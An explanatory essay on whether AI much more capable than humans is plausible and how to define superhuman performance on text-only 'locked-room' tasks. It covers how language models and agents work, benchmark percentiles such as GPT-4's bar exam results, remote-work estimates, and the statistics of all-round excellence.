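# Whether AI much more capable than humans is plausible, and how to define superhuman performance at text-only tasks

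## The claim in three parts, and how current AI systems work

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people. That description also fits a pocket calculator, so the term needs a standard. Under one working definition, an AI system is superhuman if it scores above the 90th percentile of people on locked-room tasks. A locked-room task is anything a person could do while shut in a room and able to exchange only text with the outside, including written messages, files and typed commands. Drafting a contract and finding the fault in a computer program are locked-room tasks, but fixing a tap is not.

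That definition is the first part of a larger claim. The second part is that recent progress makes such a system, and far stronger ones, a realistic prospect. The third part, on embodiment, is that such a system would bring with it skilled control of physical bodies, such as robots.

A reader can accept any one of these parts without accepting the others. Someone could regard the locked-room definition as a clear standard that no machine will meet, just as "a person who runs a mile in three minutes" is a clear description that fits nobody. Someone else could expect machines to meet the standard and still doubt the step to robots, which need hands, sensors and practice that text may not supply. The embodiment claim is also conditional, so a person who thinks the system will never exist can still believe that it would master robots if it did. The parts also need different evidence. If a machine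 proves a theorem, that is some evidence for plausibility but very little evidence that it could fold laundry with a robot.

### How the systems work

Most of these systems are built around a language model. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

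Developers first train the model to predict existing text, a stage called pretraining. They feed it passages from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and compare its predicted probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Repeating this across the whole collection takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips.

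Predicting the next word is a simple objective, but doing it well takes more than grammar. To predict the last line of a worked physics problem, a model needs something that functions as knowledge of physics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that next-word prediction is a single task, like chess, but it forces a model to acquire considerable knowledge of the world.

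A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks, so developers train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which answers human raters preferred. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, for example. Developers have used this training to build "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer.

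An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Suppose the goal is to repair a program. The model writes a command to open a file, the surrounding software executes the command and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes its next command. The loop continues until the model declares the job finished or the software cuts it off. Only text passes between the model and the world, which puts an agent at a terminal in much the same position as the person in the locked room. (Many current models also accept images and sound. The definition ignores this.)

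### Benchmarks and percentiles

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A score of 80% means that a system did 80% of the tasks correctly, but it does not show how well people would do. To compare an AI system with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose giving the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and then calculating what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

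That percentage compares the system with people. If 1,000 people take a test, the 90th percentile is the score that 900 of them do not exceed. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites this result as one of many that failed to settle anything. The score needed to reach a given percentile depends on who takes the test, and would be different for a sample of law graduates than for a sample of all adults.

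Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine with a good exam score may be unable to do the things that a person with the same score could do. An exam works as a shortcut for people because those who have some of the relevant skills usually have the others. This may not be true of a machine, so its percentile on the bar exam is weak evidence of how well it can do legal work, and the locked-room definition needs percentiles on the work itself.

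A test can cover the bare model or the model together with its tools and surrounding software. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because that is what people use and developers often do not disclose what is inside it. They admit that this is odd, like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The surrounding software can change scores greatly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. For the locked-room claim, the whole system seems the right thing to test, because the person in the room can also type commands and save files.

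### Capability and understanding

The claim is about capability, meaning what a system gets done, and not about whether the system understands anything or has experiences. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Someone who rejects that view can still accept all three parts of the claim.

This separation is common among researchers who try to measure AI. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. They concluded that a definition should refer to capabilities and not the processes behind them, partly because scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

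Mitchell disagrees, at least about intelligence. On Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), Mitchell called self-awareness a key part of intelligence and said that ChatGPT lacked it, so it stated falsehoods as confidently as truths. This objection is partly about what deserves the word "intelligence", a question the locked-room definition can leave open. It is also a prediction about performance, which the definition does cover. A system that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones will do poorly at any task where a confident mistake has serious consequences, and its percentile will drop whether or not a lack of self-awareness is the cause.

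Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness also objects in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet to learn. That may be a fair test of intelligence, but it doesn't count against the claim, which sets no limit on how much a system reads before being tested. However, a system that learned slowly while working would do worse on tasks that require learning something new.

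### One skill and many

Machines have had superhuman skill in single domains for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing else. Mitchell recalled on Science Friday that before the match, people had assumed that playing chess at that level would require general intelligence. Deep Blue proved them wrong, which shows that exceptional skill in one domain doesn't imply broad ability.

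Morris and colleagues grade AI systems on two scales. Performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks over which a system reaches that level. In their 2023 table, they gave the chess program Stockfish the highest performance rating for a narrow system, which meant it was better than every human. They rated ChatGPT, a general system, only "emerging", which meant equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

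It is harder to say how many tasks a system must handle to count as general. Scientific American notes that the DeepMind scheme doesn't specify which tasks or how many. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the two-way split and proposed five grades of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out. An agent at the fourth grade can operate across most human cognitive domains, and an agent at the fifth can operate across all of them. The locked-room claim belongs near the top of this scale because it is about text-based tasks in general.

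This is awkward to apply to real systems because their abilities are so uneven, which researchers call a jagged profile. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, on ten areas of human cognition worth ten points each. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. An average hides a gap like that, though a person who depended on the missing ability would quickly notice it.

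Agüera y Arcas nevertheless thinks that language models differ in kind from chess engines, because language is an "AGI-complete" task: once a machine masters it, users can ask for an open-ended set of things. Musser notes that human brains do not work this way, since people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas's argument is good support for breadth, and it explains why text prediction led to systems that can attempt almost any written task. It gives much less support for a high level of performance, which the locked-room claim also requires. In reply to an earlier version of the argument, Morris and colleagues said that a model that can attempt mathematics and code but is not reliably correct has generality without enough performance.

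### How physical work dropped out of the definition

Early descriptions of a generally intelligent machine routinely included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics, grease a car and have a fight. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, meant systems that could take over in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. To pass the "coffee test", usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

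In Scientific American, Mitchell traces a change in the definition of AGI to Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that things people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers could handle complex mathematics, but most robots could not fold laundry or twist a doorknob. When it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with objects, the common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

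The dates fit this account only loosely. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, and according to Morris and colleagues they already had cognitive tasks in mind, while the coffee test dates from 2010. Both kinds of definition seem to have existed for a long time, and the kind that leaves out physical tasks prevailed. OpenAI's usage is disputed. Andrej Karpathy, who was at OpenAI from the start, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AGI had originally meant a system able to do any economically valuable task, including physical ones, at human level or better. He called the removal of physical work "a pretty major concession" and guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home. Morris and colleagues, however, take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not intend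 its definition to cover robots. Both could be right if what OpenAI meant by AGI changed over time.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". *Physical AI* (2026) later used a separate term, "Physical AGI", for a system that solves unfamiliar problems in the physical world, across many domains, about as well as capable humans do.

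The locked room is more restrictive than a connected computer, where a person can watch a video or join a call. This restriction makes the comparison fair, because the person and the machine can receive exactly the same input and return the same kind of output. But it also excludes most of what Karpathy counted as the economy, so the step to embodiment needs a separate argument.

### Why the wording matters

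People who disagree about "superhuman AI" often have different systems in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at the level of one well-educated adult. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above the level of top human experts in essentially every cognitive task. It acknowledges that no human meets this standard, and it sets superintelligence higher still. Morris and colleagues call a system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults "Expert" and keep "Superhuman" for one that outperforms everybody, so a machine could pass the locked-room threshold and still be two levels below "Superhuman". Four academics argue in a *Nature* commentary, described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman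 of OpenAI said much the same of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but AGI Society found that neither had named a definition or a test. Sometimes money depends on whether a system counts as AGI. Scientific American reports that, under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must then decide whether the declaration is true.

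## Which tasks can be done from a locked room

A locked-room task needs four parts: written instructions, a text channel in and out of the room, a time limit, and a rule for scoring the text that leaves the room. A task qualifies if at least some people, each working alone, could do it well under those conditions. "Anything a person could do by exchanging text" is too loose to test, because someone with enough patience and outside helpers could bring about almost anything by letter.

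The person in the room may draw on anything they already know, so a surgeon who learned by operating can enter and write about surgery. After the door closes, new information can come only through the channel. The person can ask people outside questions but can't have them do the task, because the result would then measure someone else's ability. Only text is scored, so the set includes writing a plan for repairing a roof but not repairing it.

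### How much a text channel can carry

Without the time limit, the set would include tasks that depend on sight, because a picture can be written out as text. A picture 600 pixels wide and 600 high has 360,000 pixels, and a computer can store the colour of each one as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Suppose someone types out the picture row by row, writing every number with three digits, so that a single pixel reads "116,042,009" with a space after it. Each pixel takes 12 characters, so the whole picture takes 4,320,000. Anyone who receives the text can rebuild the picture exactly.

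An adult reads ordinary English at very roughly 250 words a minute, or about 1,500 characters with the spaces. At that speed the picture would take 48 hours to read. Nobody reads columns of digits that fast. At one number a second, the 1,080,000 numbers would take 300 hours, more than seven working weeks, and the reader would probably still not know what the picture showed. A code that used six characters a pixel would only halve the length. One second of video, at 25 frames, would run to 108 million characters in the original format.

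Naming the bird in a photograph can be done from a locked room in principle, but not within any sensible time limit. A friend outside could make it easy by writing "small, brown, red breast", but then the friend has done the visual part of the task. If the room has a computer, its occupant can get around this by writing a short program that averages the picture in blocks of ten pixels by ten and prints a dark or light character for each block. The result is a grid of 3,600 characters that a person can take in at a glance, as a picture. It seems best to rule this out, because the text-only condition is meant to keep sight out of the comparison.

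### Four versions of the room

What a person can do from the room depends on how they can communicate with the outside. The most restrictive arrangement allows one question and one answer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They had a language model write realistic scenarios of about 150 words each, and kept only those that contained all the necessary information and needed only a text reply. Their results cover 6,648 tasks, including some from construction and from maintenance and repair, since those jobs also involve writing. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the format excludes work that depends on opening and editing files, navigating software, or going back and forth with other people.

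A long correspondence restores the back-and-forth. A lawyer who receives a vague request can ask what the client wants, and a tutor can see where a pupil went wrong and try another explanation. But over several weeks, the person must also remember what each correspondent wrote and notice when an early assumption turns out to be wrong.

A computer with internet access is probably the largest addition. The occupant can now search for facts, run a program to test it, analyse a file too long to read, and place orders. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of how much software adds, although it estimates a different quantity, the share of US work tasks that a language model could help people finish much faster with no loss of quality. The estimate is about 15% for the model alone and 47% to 56% with software built around it. Some of that software combines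 language models with other generative models, such as those for images, so the increase would be smaller in a text-only room.

With voice and video, the occupant can also hear tone and timing and see what is happening outside the room. They can then take calls from customers, sit in on a meeting, or watch someone demonstrate a fault.

The text-only definition covers single answers, correspondence and computer use, as long as the person types all input and receives only text. It leaves out calls and much ordinary office software. Someone in the room can write code that draws a floor plan, but can't look at the plan to check whether the bathroom door hits the sink.

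### From Turing's teleprinter to the remote worker

The closest precursor to the locked room is the "imitation game" that the mathematician Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. They type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

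Turing thought this arrangement drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. The interrogator can't see or touch the players or demand practical demonstrations, so a machine does not lose because of how it looks. Questions could still cover almost any field of human endeavour.

The imitation game is scored differently from a locked-room task, because Turing's machine wins by passing for a person. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the player waits about 30 seconds before answering 105,621, which is wrong by 100. That mistake might help in the imitation game, but it would only lower the score on a locked-room task. The game is also too short to show whether a system can manage a month's correspondence. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of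 making the right identification after five minutes.

Machines now do well at the typed game. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges played 36 games in Finnish and made 17 correct identifications and 16 wrong ones, with 3 undecided. The researchers had predicted that judges would spot the model more often than chance. Speech has been harder. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the most convincing speech system for a human in 37.8% of its English responses, compared with 86.7% for human speakers. The two experiments used different systems and procedures, so voice may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is some reason to treat a room with a telephone as a separate test.

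A 2022 proposal called "verbal parity" used performance as the standard instead of imitation. It first required a machine to respond in writing to any written input as well as a human would. This wording did not specify which human, and it included questions that only one person in the world can answer. A tighter version required the machine to do better than 95% of English speakers at any task presented in English, which is close to the locked-room definition but with a higher threshold.

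"Any task" is still too broad, because it includes tasks at which no machine can beat 95% of people. For example, nearly everyone can reply with the word "yes", and almost no one can name the contents of a stranger's pocket. The locked-room set must therefore include only tasks that some people do better than others, with skill accounting for much of the difference.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng also emphasised performance but allowed more than text. In the "Turing-AGI Test" that Ng (2026) proposed in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, a machine or a skilled professional uses a computer with internet access, a browser and the video-calling program Zoom, but no webcam. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback, and the machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The judge doesn't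 reveal the task in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it. Ng prefers this to Turing's version partly because fooling the judges in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the original test, depended on imitating human typing errors, perhaps more than on intelligence.

Ng's candidate is in effect a remote worker, and other researchers also use remote work as a standard. The research group Epoch AI defines it as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Its *Remote Labor Index* page describes a benchmark built on this idea, with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields that represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered.

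Those projects include architecture, animation and audio, which would be hard for anyone who can't see or hear the result, so a remote-worker standard covers more tasks than can be done in a text-only room. The benchmark is still narrower than a remote job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and that a high score would not mean a system could take over a whole digital profession.

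### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, has a similar setup but is about understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes someone who knows only English sitting in a room full of Chinese symbols and following an English rulebook for manipulating them. People outside send in questions in Chinese and receive correct answers, but the person in the room does not understand Chinese.

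Searle reasoned that if running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese. The person in the room runs it without understanding Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough. The most common reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and the system as a whole understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, walk out of the room, and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

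Both sides of this dispute assume that the answers from the room are good, whereas the locked-room definition is only about how good they are.

### The task in the room and the result outside

Many cases seem hard to classify because people outside the room act on the text. For example, an occupant who is asked what is in a stranger's pocket can only guess if the exchange is limited to one question and one answer. If correspondence is allowed, the occupant can write to the stranger and ask. This is a fair locked-room task, though it tests tact or persuasion.

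Surgery is harder to classify. In 2008 David Nott, a British surgeon volunteering in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had to remove what remained of a 16-year-old's infected arm, along with the shoulder blade and collarbone. Bai reported in *Text Messages Guide a Doctor Through Surgery in the Congo* (2008) that Nott had never performed this amputation, which surgeons in the UK do only about ten times a year. Nott texted Meirion Thomas, a colleague in London who had done it before, and Thomas texted back instructions. May (2008), in *Surgeon carries out Congo op by text*, called the operation life-saving. Thomas could have written his instructions from a locked room, but Nott had to be with the patient to operate. The boy's survival depended on both of them, and the messages would have been of little use to someone without surgical training.

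The result outside the room can still be used to judge the text, and is sometimes the best measure, but it is fair only if everything else stays the same. Comparing Thomas with a machine would require surgeons with equal skill, the same equipment and the same willingness to trust what they read. Work that someone outside does in response to the text is also not a locked-room task, so emailing a plumber counts but the plumber's repair of the tap does not.

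Running a company by letter raises the question of authority. The philosopher John Stuart Mill worked for the East India Company from 1823 to 1858, when it governed much of India by post from London. In an autobiographical passage reprinted in *Mill on India*, he says he became, in practice, the chief conductor of the Company's correspondence with India about the "Native States". According to *John Stuart Mill and Royal India* (2009), he wrote about one draft a week, and the Company's directors or the Board of Control heavily revised some of them.

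Drafting those despatches fits the correspondence version of the room. But they had an effect because officials in India answered to the Company, and that authority is not a skill. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) sorted 13,275 AI applications by the work they help with and found none under "authorize" or "assign". It suggests that people's preferences and worries about accountability may be part of the reason. If a machine ran a company badly because nobody would take orders from it, that would not show that it lacked judgement, so a fair test has to give the person and the machine the same authority.

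Composing is easier to do from the room because musicians can write out a score in ordinary letters and numbers. A composer could send out the score of a string quartet for other people to play, and the same players should perform every entry.

Designing a laboratory experiment and interpreting the data also belong to the set, but handling the samples does not. With a computer, a biologist in the room could write a protocol, order the work from a contract laboratory and analyse the measurements that come back. Both the person and the machine would have to wait for the cells to grow, and neither would know about a cloudy flask or an odd smell unless a technician mentioned it.

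### Skill that people cannot put into words

A common objection, illustrated by the cloudy flask, is that the definition leaves out tacit and perceptual skill. Experts know a great deal that they can't write down, and a text-only arrangement may work because someone outside supplies what is missing. Nott's own account supports this. The Australian business site SmartCompany quotes Nott as saying that the instructions were clear "because we have operated together many times". A high score in the room might therefore depend heavily on what the reader already knows.

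The objection is partly mistaken, because not all tacit skill needs eyes or hands. A strong chess player often can't explain why a position feels dangerous, and an editor may not be able to say what is wrong with a sentence. Both could still show their skill in text from inside the room, because they would only have to send a good move or correction, not explain how they found it.

The objection is right about perceptual skill. Reading an X-ray and noticing that a patient looks worse than yesterday are not locked-room tasks, so a system could pass every locked-room task and still be poor at both. This would be a serious fault in a definition of human ability as a whole, but it only limits the scope of a definition of superhuman performance at text-only tasks. It is also a reason not to describe a system that passes as better than doctors at "medicine". The definition leaves open whether such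 a system would acquire the missing skills once it had sensors and a body.

### How much paid work the set covers

There is no standard measure of how much paid work could be done through a text-only channel, so an estimate has to start from remote work. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used surveys of workers in almost 1,000 US occupations. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day or handling objects was very important to the job. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs and 46% of all wages. They call this an upper bound because the method doesn't account for anything that would make working from home difficult but not impossible. It classes 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and excluding them would lower the share of jobs by about six percentage points.

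Epoch AI later used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label individual tasks in the same database. The model classed 34% of tasks as remote, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classed as remote. Epoch AI attributes the difference from Dingel and Neiman's estimate to the pandemic temporarily changing people's standards for what they could do adequately from home. Andrej Karpathy's guess that 10% to 20% of the economy is work someone could do from home looks low compared with the 2020 estimate, but about right compared with the 13% of occupations.

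*Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of full US workdays in 2025 were worked from home or another remote location. Yet only 9% to 10% of US job postings in mid-2026 offered even one remote day a week. Employers in the same industry hiring for the same kind of job differed widely in how often they offered remote work. Hansen and colleagues conclude that treating suitability for remote work as a purely technical limit is often misleading, because it also depends on how an employer chooses to design a job. The share of work that can be done from a locked room could grow without any change in technology if employers put more of their business in writing.

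For now, 34% is a reasonable ceiling on the share of tasks that can be done through text alone. The actual share must be lower, because remote tasks include phone calls, video meetings and visual design, but any estimate of how much lower is a guess. If a third to a half of remote tasks need voice or sight, roughly 17% to 23% of all tasks would remain, though their share of hours or pay could be different.

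Counting whole tasks also misses the written parts of other work. Cai and colleagues found that many O*NET tasks combine several activities, which they had to separate before they could tell where AI applied. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen the database for tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They found that 62.6% qualified, including many that are only partly text. On these figures, a system that mastered text-only tasks could do perhaps a fifth of US work tasks outright and help with more than half.

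## Better than 90% of which people, and on what terms

For a task t, let S(t) be the system's score and Q₉₀(t) the 90th-percentile score in a group of people who do the same task. The system passes the task if

S(t) > Q₉₀(t)

The value of Q₉₀ depends on the reference population and on how long its members had, which tools they could use and how much they could spend. "Better than 90% of people" specifies none of these. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the same criticism of definitions of AGI. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort each side gets, and these unstated choices largely determine whether a system counts as AGI.

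The formula doesn't work for very hard or very easy tasks. If 95 people out of 100 score zero, the threshold is zero and a system passes with a single mark. If 15 out of 100 get full marks, the threshold is full marks and no system can exceed it. A task is usable if more than a tenth of the group score above zero and no more than a tenth get full marks.

Luck also affects the result. In a random sample of 100 people, the 90th-ranked score could easily be anywhere from the 84th to the 96th percentile of the population they came from, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) deals with this by testing whole families of similar tasks. A system passes a family if its average lead over a group of human experts is at least about twice the standard error of that lead. Suppose a family has 25 tasks, the system leads by 4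 points on average, and the individual leads have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10/√25 = 2, so the system just passes. With 400 tasks, a lead of one point would also pass, so passing shows that the lead is real but not necessarily large.

### All adults, trained adults and professionals

If the reference population is all adults, "better than 90% of people" is a trivial threshold for specialist work. Fewer than one person in a thousand reads Finnish, so if a random sample of the world's adults had to translate a Finnish contract, well over 90% would score zero. A system that got one clause right would pass the threshold, but its translation would be no help to someone about to sign the contract. Proving theorems has the same problem, because most adults have never written a proof that a mathematician would accept. The threshold is more demanding for things that nearly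 everyone practises, such as following written instructions or explaining a mistake politely.

Morris and colleagues avoid the zeros by counting only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. This is a clear improvement, but someone still has to decide how much skill is enough, and the threshold drops again if the translators include everyone who has taken an evening class in Finnish.

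Working professionals are easier to identify, and they usually set a higher standard because examiners and employers have already selected them. Suppose that scores on a task follow a bell curve, that professionals average 1.5 standard deviations above the average adult, and that their scores are half as spread out. The 90th percentile of all adults is 1.28 standard deviations above the adult average. A system with that score would be at only about the 33rd percentile of professionals. To reach the professionals' 90th percentile, it would need to score 2.14 standard deviations above the adult average, which fewer than 2% of adults do.

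Some tasks don't belong to any profession. Hardly anyone writes condolence letters for a living, so the natural comparison is with adults who have written a few. Some professions are too small for a percentile to mean much. If only 12 people in the world can read a certain script, the 90th percentile is the second-best person's score.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4's reported place in the top tenth on a bar exam shows how much the reference population matters. OpenAI announced the result for the model, now long out of date, in March 2023. The test was a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297 out of 400, while OpenAI reported 298.

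Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the percentile. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report did not cite a source for this one. The figure matches a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking the exam.

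Martínez therefore compared the same score with other groups. An Illinois chart for July put it at about the 68th percentile. For first-time candidates Martínez assumed a bell curve with an average of 287.6 and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York, which gave the 62nd percentile. The last group was first-time candidates who passed. On the same curve, 31% of first-timers fall below 270, the usual pass mark, and 69% pass. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-timers, and half of those it beat had failed. It therefore beat 31 out of every 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, but the results section and the arithmetic both support 45%.)

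| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 did worst on the essays, the part of the exam most like legal work. The essays are also the least certain part of the score, because the researchers who ran the test graded them without the official marking guide or official graders' training. The true essay score could be higher or lower. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, those researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Even so, the February figure is a poor basis for claims about lawyers, or even bar candidates in general, because it comes from a group in which most people had already failed the exam.

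GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. When Martínez gave it the multiple-choice questions with only a request to answer them, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. That 34-point gap is twice the gap between GPT-4's percentile among July candidates and its percentile among those who passed.

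Martínez also objects that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had in effect absorbed the books in training. This objection is weaker for locked-room tasks, since the person in the room may also use anything they learned before entering.

### How rare it is to be in the top tenth at everything

One person in ten is in the top tenth at any given task. But the definition refers to locked-room tasks in general, and very few people are in the top tenth at many different things. If ten abilities were completely independent, so that being good at one made a person no more or less likely to be good at the others, the chance of being in the top tenth at all ten would be 0.1¹⁰. That is one in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

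Abilities are correlated, which makes all-round excellence much more common than it would be if they were independent. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac simulated the intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability of 20 million people, using correlations from earlier research. The largest was 0.42, between conscientiousness and emotional stability. In the simulation, 85 people in a million were at least two standard deviations above average on all three traits, compared with about 12 in a million if the traits were independent.

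The same reasoning works for ten abilities if every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. Each person's score on ability number i can then be written as

Xᵢ = √0.5 × G + √0.5 × Eᵢ

Here G is a factor that affects all ten of a person's abilities, and Eᵢ affects only one of them. G and the Eᵢ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any two abilities share half their variance, which gives the correlation of 0.5.

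To be in the top tenth, a person needs Xᵢ to be above 1.28. For someone whose shared factor G has the value g, the probability of this is Φ(g − 1.81), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, and 1.81 is 1.28 divided by √0.5. Once g is fixed, only the independent parts are left to vary, so the chance of being in the top tenth at all ten is Φ(g − 1.81)¹⁰. Averaging over the whole population, with φ(g) for the height of the bell curve at g, gives

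P = ∫ Φ(g − 1.81)¹⁰ φ(g) dg ≈ 0.0016

or one person in about 620. Someone with an average shared factor has only a 3.5% chance at each ability and practically no chance of managing all ten. Someone three standard deviations above average has an 88% chance at each and a 29% chance at all ten, but only about one person in 740 is that far above average.

A correlation of 0.5 seems high for skills as far apart as tax law and Finnish translation, which few people study together. For a varied set of professional skills, the true share is probably much lower than one in 620.

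Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, found the same effect in real body measurements. He counted how many of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel were about average in ten dimensions used to design clothing. He defined "about average" generously, as roughly the middle 30% of the men on each dimension. Of the 1,055 men of about average height, 302 were also about average in chest size, and 143 of those were also about average in sleeve length. Only 6 men were left after seven measurements, and none after all ten. If the measurements had been unrelated, the expected number left after seven would have been less than one, so correlation between them raised the number who remained.

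### Every task or 90% of tasks

If the definition required a pass on every task, it would become stricter each time someone thought of another task. Requiring a pass on 90% of tasks is much more stable. On the model above, with every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, the proportion of people who would qualify is:

| Number of tasks | Top tenth at every task | Top tenth at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
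| 10 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 195 |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 790 |
| Unlimited | Nobody | 1 in 1,000 |

With independent abilities, dropping the requirement from ten tasks to nine raises the proportion from one in ten billion to one in 110 million.

These figures describe people, and people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. But a machine could be far above the threshold on 99 tasks and hopeless at the hundredth, so whether it qualifies could depend on whether the definition requires every task or 90% of them. Morris and colleagues don't give an exact figure, but they expect that a general system will need to pass a very high percentage of tasks, though probably not 100%, because individual people are inconsistent too and still count as generally intelligent.

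ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) offers a case for the stricter rule. It argues that AGI will have arrived only when no one can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. OpenAI's o3 model had just solved more than 90% of a public set of puzzles, but some of those it missed were easy for people. A 90% rule would allow such failures, even though they may reflect a wider weakness.

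However, no one could ever show that a system had passed under the rule that every task must count, because no one can list every task. Morris and colleagues suggest adding new tasks to the test over time. They argue that any failures testers have not found will eventually be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

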